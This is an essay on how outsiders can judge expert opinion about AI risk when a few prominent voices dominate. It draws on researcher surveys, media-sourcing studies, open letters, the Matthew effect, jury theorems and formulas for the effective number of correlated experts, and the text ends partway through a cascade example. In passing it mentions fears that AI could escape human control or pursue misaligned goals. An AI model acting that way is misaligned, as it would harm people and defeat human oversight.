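# How far to trust expert opinion on AI when a few prominent voices shape the apparent consensus

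## What expert agreement can and cannot tell an outsider

Most people who want to know what experts think about artificial intelligence (AI) hear from only a few heads of AI companies, scientists with famous prizes and well-known critics. Many of these people talk above all about the danger that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and the idea has reached ordinary politics. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control. But when *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% of 3,718 answers concerned existential risk, the danger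 that advanced AI causes extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. Deliberate malicious use came first, at about 11%, and ordinary misuse, misinformation and lost jobs also ranked well above existential risk.

Readers can easily draw too much from this contrast, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing she thinks possible. She may give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still name online fraud, because fraud is happening now. One in twenty is a typical estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 3% figure is also old for this field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* pointed out that the researchers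 answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they reply. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A writer can therefore find genuine figures to support either the claim that researchers fear catastrophe or the claim that they mostly worry about other things.

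### Representativeness and reliability

A reported expert consensus on AI can be judged by its representativeness and its reliability. Representativeness is how closely it matches the spread of views among practitioners, the people who do AI research or engineering for a living, whether or not the public has heard of them. Reliability is how likely the opinion is to be true. A good survey can show how representative a reported consensus is without showing how reliable it is.

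An accurate poll of experts can still mislead outsiders if most of the experts are wrong. In 1980, for example, such a poll of stomach specialists would have shown that most blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

AI's own history has the opposite case. In the 2000s most researchers in computer vision put little faith in deep neural networks, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio belonged to the small group that persisted with them. A journalist who quoted only those three would have misreported the field and been right about where it was going: in 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. (Nobody keeps a list of the small groups that persisted and were wrong, so the story is a poor argument for trusting mavericks in general.)

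How representative a survey is also depends heavily on who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member at a Harvard University event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. However, the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. When experts are divided, any single figure, even an accurate median, misstates what many of them think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. According to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most bullish quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least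 bullish quarter expected 10%.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. An outsider who trusts the inventors of modern AI still has to choose between their views on this risk.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe, with no opinions of her own in the field that she would trust over theirs. Reputation will not settle it, because an expert in Goldman's strong sense has many true beliefs about the field's main questions and the skill to answer new ones. A person can know every paper and every counterargument and still be largely wrong on those questions. Goldman listed five kinds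 of evidence the novice might still use: the arguments the two experts give, agreement by other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

**Arguments** give a novice limited help because she cannot check most of the premises. She can still watch how experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other does not, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a skilled debater can give the same impression. In debates about AI, experts often fail to address each other's claims because they use the same terms to mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly, and it collects individual estimates ranging from practically zero to 99.9%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that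 matches people at most intellectual work, has no settled definition either. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define it when they asked whether AGI was inevitable, so the 51% of respondents who agreed were each relying on their own definition. Even terms that seem nearly synonymous can produce different answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that researchers gave much later dates for "full automation of labor" than for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

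Private evidence also makes debates between experts less informative to a novice. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, test systems that outsiders have not seen. When a lab employee says that progress inside is faster than it looks, an academic critic may have nothing specific to rebut, so the novice learns little from the critic's failure to rebut it.

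Goldman argued that each additional expert who agrees adds evidence only to the extent that she reached her view independently of the others. Agreement is also weaker evidence when its terms are vague. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory could have put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, so the signatures show that these people thought the risk deserved priority but not how likely they thought it was.

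Degrees, prizes and senior posts are **appraisals**, because established experts confer them. Many people in AI have them, but they often don't bear on the question being asked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, introduces Bengio as a Turing Award recipient and the most cited living scientist before it quotes his estimate of a 20% chance that things turn out catastrophically. The award is good evidence that he understands neural networks, but the committee did not assess his ability to estimate the probability of catastrophe. LeCun received the same award and thinks catastrophe is much less likely.

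An expert's **interests** are easier to look up. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Anyone can find out who employs a speaker on AI, but it is harder to tell which way that interest biases the speaker, since a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous may be sincere or may be advertising its power. A bias shared by a whole field is harder still to detect, because the colleagues who vouch for one another all have it.

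Goldman thought that **track records** might be the novice's best source of evidence. In his example, a layperson in 2000 cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true has therefore shown her expertise even to people who know no astronomy. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recorded forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Anyone can check these forecasts within months.

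The largest claims can't be checked this way, a difficulty Irving (2026) raises in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, that will hardly refute a forecast of 50%. An outsider could look instead at the same person's record on short-range questions, but that only helps if the same skill answers both. Researchers disagree even about how unpredictable sudden jumps in AI capability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Track records, the source of evidence Goldman rated highest, therefore help an outsider judge forecasts of next year's test scores but are a very poor guide to forecasts of extinction.

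### Six groups of experts

People use the word "expert" for at least six groups, and some of the disagreement about AI arises because these groups can see different things.

*Lab researchers* build and test the newest models, often months before anyone else can use them. Concern among them goes well beyond a few famous names. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, in which AI does the work of improving AI. But signatories select themselves, and the list doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

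*Lab executives* see the same systems as the researchers and are also responsible for companies that raise money on their prospects. They tend to expect faster progress than other experts. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts their predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 with the expert panel's longer timelines. Executives and researchers overlap, since the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

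*Academics* can criticise the companies without contradicting an employer, though many have to work from what the companies publish. They also dominate some surveys. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. On some questions, academics and lab staff may agree more than their public quarrels suggest. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks.

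*AI safety specialists* study how advanced systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They know the arguments about extinction better than most machine-learning researchers do. But they are also more likely to have entered their field because those arguments had already persuaded them, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to enter it.

*Economists* know how slowly firms have adopted earlier technologies and what happened to jobs and growth when they did, but they have no special knowledge of what the next model will be able to do. *Superforecasters* are generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-term predictions on subjects such as elections, wars and technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more by 2028. The median expert said 2030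 and the median member of the public 2037, although generalists might be expected to be more cautious about AI than specialists.

Prominent voices are people whose views on AI reach the public or policymakers far more often than an ordinary practitioner's. They can come from any of the six, and someone can become one suddenly.

### From private belief to perceived consensus

Until September 2026, few people outside the industry had heard of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The events that followed are a short example of how a private belief becomes an apparent consensus. Someone states a view and gets publicity for it, others take it up, and outsiders conclude that the experts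 agree.

Experts never publicly state many of their beliefs. The Center for AI Safety introduced its one-sentence 2023 statement by saying that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their private fears when they speak to the press. If he is right, the public record understates the alarm inside the labs. But he is only one witness, and outsiders cannot check the conversations he describes. Colleagues who felt no such fear had little reason to post anything, so silence may reflect either view.

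Publicity is a further, harsher filter on which voices outsiders hear. Coxon's post drew 24.1 million views within about two days. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, described how the story rose to the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage while dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. O'Donovan and colleagues blame a few powerful voices for the narrowness of public debate, and Coxon's case suggests that drama can have the same effect. Publicity can also distort wording. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, complains that repetition can turn Coxon's "could" into a date.

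By 10 September Zeteo had listed nine experts with similar warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported the support of leading figures, including Paul Christiano, who said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It would be unfair to call all of this imitation. Christiano had co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 and is unlikely to have got the worry from Coxon. The post may have changed when people spoke more than what they believed. But a newspaper reader cannot tell the difference, and nine warnings in a week look like nine separate discoveries. This harms reliability, because the reader treats the warnings as independent evidence when they may partly repeat one argument, whereas silence and selective publicity chiefly harm representativeness.

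*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI (AI whose goals depart from what people intend) pose a significant threat. Its evidence is the 2023 statement, remarks by Bengio and three company leaders, and one survey. Only the survey sampled ordinary researchers, and 38% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is a large minority rather than a consensus, but the claim may still be true, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably call it a significant threat. Practitioners who read such claims may also adjust what they are willing to say in public to fit what they think their colleagues believe.

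## How a few people come to speak for AI research

People outside the field hear from most AI experts through the news, so journalists strongly influence who is seen as an expert. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets, and the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises their results. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

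### Who gets quoted

Sector shares don't show whether journalists quote many people from industry or the same few again and again. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted individuals. For Britain and the United States separately, they took the 150 most-cited academics who listed AI or a related specialty on Google Scholar. They then searched major news outlets for every AI story that named one of them, up to September 2019. (They left out Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions despite having died in 1954.)

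| Group | UK news mentions | UK citations | US news mentions | US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Employed by a company (20 UK, 29 US) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Never mentioned (92 UK, 84 US) | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

All of these people were near the top of their profession, yet more than half had never appeared in an AI story. Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a scholar's citations and her press mentions, but scholars with a company job had about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States. Those multiples are very uncertain, and press attention may lead to company jobs rather than the reverse, since companies like to hire already well-known academics. The sample also excludes researchers with fewer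 citations and anyone without an academic email address, which leaves out most chief executives. It shows how unevenly the press treated leading academics, but the figure for AI news as a whole could be quite different.

The 17 British technology journalists the team interviewed said they went back to the same people because a new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. One reporter admitted that journalists stick, perhaps for too long, with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Some also copied quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories, so a researcher who appeared once was likely to appear several more times without having said anything new.

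Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. She also noticed that the newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The study covers only one newspaper over three months, and many of the articles were about companies, whose staff a reporter would naturally quote. But earlier work points the same way. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes Canadian research that found very few critical voices in the country's established media.

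*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that studies of AI coverage mostly map its themes and tone. The closest recent figure on concentration is about a reporter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, and the journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of them. His contacts may therefore have shaped a noticeable part of that coverage. None of these newer studies measures how many quotations go to the same few experts. The best count is still the one from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the share could be higher or lower today.

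### Prizes, followings and hearings

A reporter has perhaps half a sentence to explain why readers should listen to someone, and a prize fits in that space. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) introduced Geoffrey Hinton as the "Godfather of AI" and the winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Nobel committee honoured work on neural networks that he had done mainly in the 1980s, but reporters now mention the prize whatever subject he is speaking about.

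Social media can make someone an authority even if they have no formal title. One OpenAI employee has a large following on X under the name roon. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, with his real name. According to his post, the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon" and listed him that way, presumably because more readers would recognise the pseudonym.

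Legislators also turn people into authorities by calling them as witnesses. In May 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, together with an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry. In July it heard Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The witnesses disagreed with one another, but all six were executives or senior figures with established public positions. A committee has good reason to want such people, because they can commit a company to something or defend a position under questioning, but it learns little from them about what ordinary engineers think. Testifying before the Senate also gives witnesses a credential that reporters can cite when they next quote them.

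### What a list of signatures measures

Open letters seem to solve this problem because they replace one famous voice with hundreds or thousands of names. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, organised the pause letter of March 2023 (reproduced as *FLI open letter*), which more than 50,000 people signed. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.

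For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 of the early signatories what they had meant by signing. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, they reported that many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and that many were not mainly concerned about existential risk. These signatories had wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators along or to get the public's attention. All 37 thought companies were releasing advanced AI dangerously fast. They had chosen to take part and were not a random sample, so their answers can't be used to estimate what percentage of the 50,000 signatories held these views, but they do show that some people signed without wanting a pause.

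Missing names are just as hard to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. *On the FLI Open Letter* recounts that he still called it a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing. Anyone who counted non-signatories as unworried would have misclassified one of the people most worried about AI.

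Researchers who run a survey know how many people they invited and can report how many didn't respond, but an open letter lists only the people who signed. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023. Yann LeCun did not, and outsiders can guess why, since he has dismissed such fears in public. Ordinary practitioners have no such public record, so their missing names could mean that they disagreed, worried about their employers, disliked the wording or never heard of the statement. If the organisers had emailed twice as many people, they would probably have collected more names without anyone's opinion having changed.

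The number of people who sign a statement can be poor evidence of what researchers think, as the October 2025 statement on superintelligence shows. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. On the day of the launch, AFP reported more than 700 of them, including Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon. That evening the Future of Life Institute, which also organised this statement, put the total at more than 15,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later gave more than 50,000. Members of the public could sign, so the growth is little evidence of researchers' views. The newsletter described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and singled out five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time. But a varied group isn't necessarily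 a representative one. Bloomberg named only two signatories in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* says the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely. A list of signatures like the statement's own could not establish whether scientists had reached that consensus.

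*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it, so the share of eligible people who signed can be roughly estimated. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or 4% overall. Those headcounts presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share among practitioners may well be higher. Senior people also signed at a much higher rate than junior staff. But the calculation doesn't show why Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's AI staff. They may have been more worried. The organisers may also have had more friends at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed too.

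The blogger admires the statement partly for its vagueness. Because it requested only the tools for slowing AI development, people could sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. Among the OpenAI signatories, Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. But wording that attracts more signatories also makes their position easier to misreport. Stan (2026) reported the request accurately on the day of the launch, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A day later, ABC7 ran a CNN wire story headlined *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which attributed to Ball, and to everyone who had signed on the same terms, an opinion he had taken care not to express.

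### Concentration inside the field

Researchers also concentrate their attention on a few colleagues, and the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation in 1968. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that they tended to get too much credit for joint work and their lesser-known co-authors too little. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have will be given more. A scientist who becomes known gets better students, more money and more readers, which bring her more citations, and the citations make her better known. Two equally able researchers can therefore end up with very different reputations because one had an early success.

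Citations have become more unequally distributed. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen reported in 2021, from data on about four million scientists in many fields, that the share of all citations going to the most-cited 1% rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. This does not prove that the Matthew effect is at work, because better research would also attract more citations. In the lists that Brennen and colleagues compiled, the ten most-cited people in each country received between a fifth and just over a quarter of the citations, while the ten most quoted received at least 70% of the news mentions. By these figures, news mentions were about three times as concentrated as citations, and they went largely to different people.

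The price of computing power also contributes to concentration in AI. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that companies had built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry had risen less steeply, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024, while universities still produced more of the most-cited research. So academics can speak with authority about much of the science, but journalists who want first-hand knowledge of the strongest systems have to go to a handful of companies. Most of the practitioners whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, though most respondents were university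 staff, who may resent that role more.

### What happened when star scientists died

Eminent scientists do little harm to research if they only attract attention, but if their presence keeps other ideas out, even an accurate report of what a field believes would reflect their influence. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for evidence of such exclusion in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each important recent paper from these researchers' laboratories, a matching program used keywords and wording to find the papers closest to it in subject. The study treated each resulting cluster as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields.

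Research topics rise and fall even when no eminent scientist dies, so the economists needed a comparison. They chose 31,142 subfields around papers by eminent scientists who had not died, matching the papers on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. They then compared the change in the affected subfields after a death with the change in the comparison subfields over the same years.

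The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline after five years. Most of these newcomers had done little or no work on the topic before, and they brought more recent ideas from elsewhere. The increase was greatest, at about 38%, among papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. The newcomers shifted effort into the subfield from other work and did not write more papers in total.

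Few of the 452 stars held posts that would have let them keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In their last five years, only three sat on the funding panels of the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because challenging a star seemed unlikely to succeed. The newcomers' gain was indeed larger where the dead scientist had been more highly cited. It tended to be smaller where the star's close collaborators held influential posts, although both comparisons are correlations and some of the differences are not statistically significant. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They are more careful in the published article, where they allow that gatekeeping may help a young field to build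 on shared assumptions, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

The economists doubt that their finding applies to industrial research, or to fields that depend on scarce and expensive equipment, where they expect insiders to take over from insiders. Frontier AI research fits both descriptions. A biologist with a new idea could move into a dead rival's subfield with an ordinary laboratory and a grant, but nobody can train a frontier model with those resources. Newcomers in AI have also succeeded without waiting for leaders to die, as when neural networks took over computer vision within a few years of 2012, while most of the field's leaders were alive and working. The study may still be a reason to treat a lack of open challenges to a famous AI researcher's approach as weak evidence that colleagues have considered the alternatives and rejected them.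 It is less useful for judging public arguments about AI risk, because it measured papers and grants rather than opinions, and because the famous people in those arguments regularly contradict one another.

### The case for listening to famous people

Outsiders need some way to decide which researchers to listen to. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from 43,325 AI papers posted online in just over four years, and those papers had 165,226 authors. No minister or newspaper reader can consult that many people, or tell from their papers which of them to take seriously. Merton saw the same problem inside science and thought the Matthew effect was useful there in some ways, even though it was unfair to individuals. Researchers who can't read everything start with the names they know, so a good idea from a well-known scientist spreads quickly.

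Fame can also be a reward for having been right, as it largely was for Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Someone picking experts by reputation in 2015 would have found all three. O'Donovan and colleagues have good grounds to complain that a few powerful voices are unrepresentative, but that doesn't show those voices are less likely to be correct. Showing that would require comparing their actual predictions.

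This defence works better for a reputation among colleagues than for one in the press. Other researchers gave Hinton his standing over decades, after they had tried his methods and found that they worked. Journalists choose sources partly because they reply quickly, speak clearly and have a company to help arrange the interview. These are sensible reasons, since readers need experts they can understand, and a chief executive is the right person to ask what his company will build next. But the ten most-cited scholars in Brennen's American list received only 3.6% of the news mentions, so press coverage is probably a poor guide to which researchers other scientists rate most highly.

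Hinton is among the best people an editor could call for an explanation of how neural networks learn. But he cannot tell her much about how many researchers share his fears, and neither can a less famous colleague, because researchers often misjudge what the rest of their field thinks.

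## How shared sources reduce the value of agreement

Outsiders usually take agreement among most experts as evidence that the experts are right, and as stronger evidence the more of them there are. Both inferences depend on how the experts came to agree. If a thousand people read an answer in the same paper, they may have tested it once or not at all, rather than the thousand times they would have if each had worked it out separately.

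### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting large groups. His jury theorem applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

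Real juries break the second assumption because all the jurors hear the same witnesses. Dietrich and List show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which may be well below 100%. If the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, even a jury of a million will reach the wrong verdict about one time in ten. Dietrich and List think the same holds for many expert panels. Researchers who all forecast AI progress from the same published test scores are in much the same position as the jurors.

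Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence. If we look only at cases with the same evidence, the jurors' remaining mistakes might be independent. But when that evidence is misleading, most jurors will probably get the answer wrong, so the assumption of competence fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable. An outsider still gains by asking more experts, but the gain may be small.

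### The effective number of experts

Many questions about AI have a number for an answer, such as a date or a percentage, and for these a short calculation shows how small the gain can be. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ². The errors of any two experts have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always make the same mistake. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking an average divides the total by *n*²:

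Variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent experts would have the variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of experts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Actual experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
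| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten experts count as about 3.6 independent experts, and a thousand count as about 5. Adding more can never raise the count above 5, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.2 can arise when a fifth of the variance in each expert's errors comes from something they all share, such as a misleading data set. Averaging many experts' opinions cancels nearly all of the other four-fifths but doesn't reduce the shared part.

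Suppose each expert's forecast of some AI milestone is typically off by ten years. The average of a thousand independent forecasts would be off by about four months. If the experts' errors were correlated at ρ = 0.2, that average would be off by about four and a half years, not much better than the roughly five years for an average of ten experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each extra source also falls quickly. In this example, adding an eleventh correlated expert is worth about a tenth of an independent one.

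Increasing a survey from 100 respondents to several thousand therefore gives a more precise estimate of what the field believes, provided that those who reply resemble those who don't. But it does almost nothing to correct mistakes that the whole field shares.

Finding experts whose mistakes have different causes helps more than adding experts to existing groups. Suppose there are two groups of 500 experts each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups. Together they count as about 4 independent experts. Doubling the size of both groups would barely change that figure, but adding a third, unrelated group of the same kind would raise it to about 6.

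The correlation in the formula is between experts' errors, which people easily confuse with agreement between their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next solar eclipse because each of them can calculate it, and whatever tiny errors remain may be unrelated. Their agreement therefore doesn't mean that they count as one astronomer. The effective number also doesn't measure how good the experts are, since five independent guesses from people who know nothing still count as five but are worth very little.

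Measuring ρ requires knowing the experts' errors, and therefore the true answers. We have those for forecasts of last year's test scores but not for forecasts of human extinction, so any value of ρ for extinction is a guess based on how the experts formed their views. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) asked what a decision-maker should do if she knows how good each source is on its own but nothing about how the sources are related. If she is choosing between two actions and wants the best result she can guarantee, she should use one source and ignore the others. This strategy guards against the worst possible correlation, and even with that goal, several sources can help in more complicated decisions. Still, the result shows that the case for relying on the number of experts who agree depends heavily on knowing something about how their views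 are related.

### When some voices have more influence

The calculation so far weights every expert equally, but the public hears some experts far more than others. Let *w* be each expert's share of influence on the opinion that reaches the public, with the shares adding up to 1. If the experts' errors are independent and each have variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ²Σ*w*², and the effective number of experts is 1 / Σ*w*².

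Squaring the shares makes the largest ones dominate the sum. Suppose one voice has 30% of the influence and 1,000 people divide the rest equally. The prominent voice adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum, and the other 1,000 together add about 0.0005. The reciprocal of the sum is about 11, so the group is equivalent to about 11 equal voices. That number would still be about 11 if a million more people joined and the prominent voice kept its 30%.

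In 2019, Brennen and colleagues counted news mentions of 150 leading American academics in AI and found that ten received 70% of the mentions and 84 received none. If influence were exactly proportional to mentions, the 150 academics would be equivalent to at most about 20 equally influential voices, and fewer if the top ten had unequal shares. This is a rough estimate because mentions are a crude measure of influence, and a journalist may mention a scientist without reporting her opinions.

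Unequal influence and correlated errors together reduce the value of agreement more than either does alone. With both, the effective number of voices is 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σ*w*²), and a correlation of 0.2 reduces the 11 voices to fewer than 4. A dominant voice does less harm if that expert is much more accurate than everyone else, so these formulas are only a starting point for deciding how much weight to give different groups of experts.

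### How a cascade starts

Experts can start with independent evidence and still reach an agreement that reflects very little of it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt a behaviour, but the model applies equally well to signing a public statement.

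Suppose the statement is as likely to be right as wrong, and each person wants to sign only if it is right. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. People can see who has signed or declined before them, but not why.

1. The first person has only her own evidence. She signs if it favours the statement and declines if it doesn't, so everyone after her can work out what her evidence was.
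2. The second person sees that she signed. If his evidence also favours the statement, he signs. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
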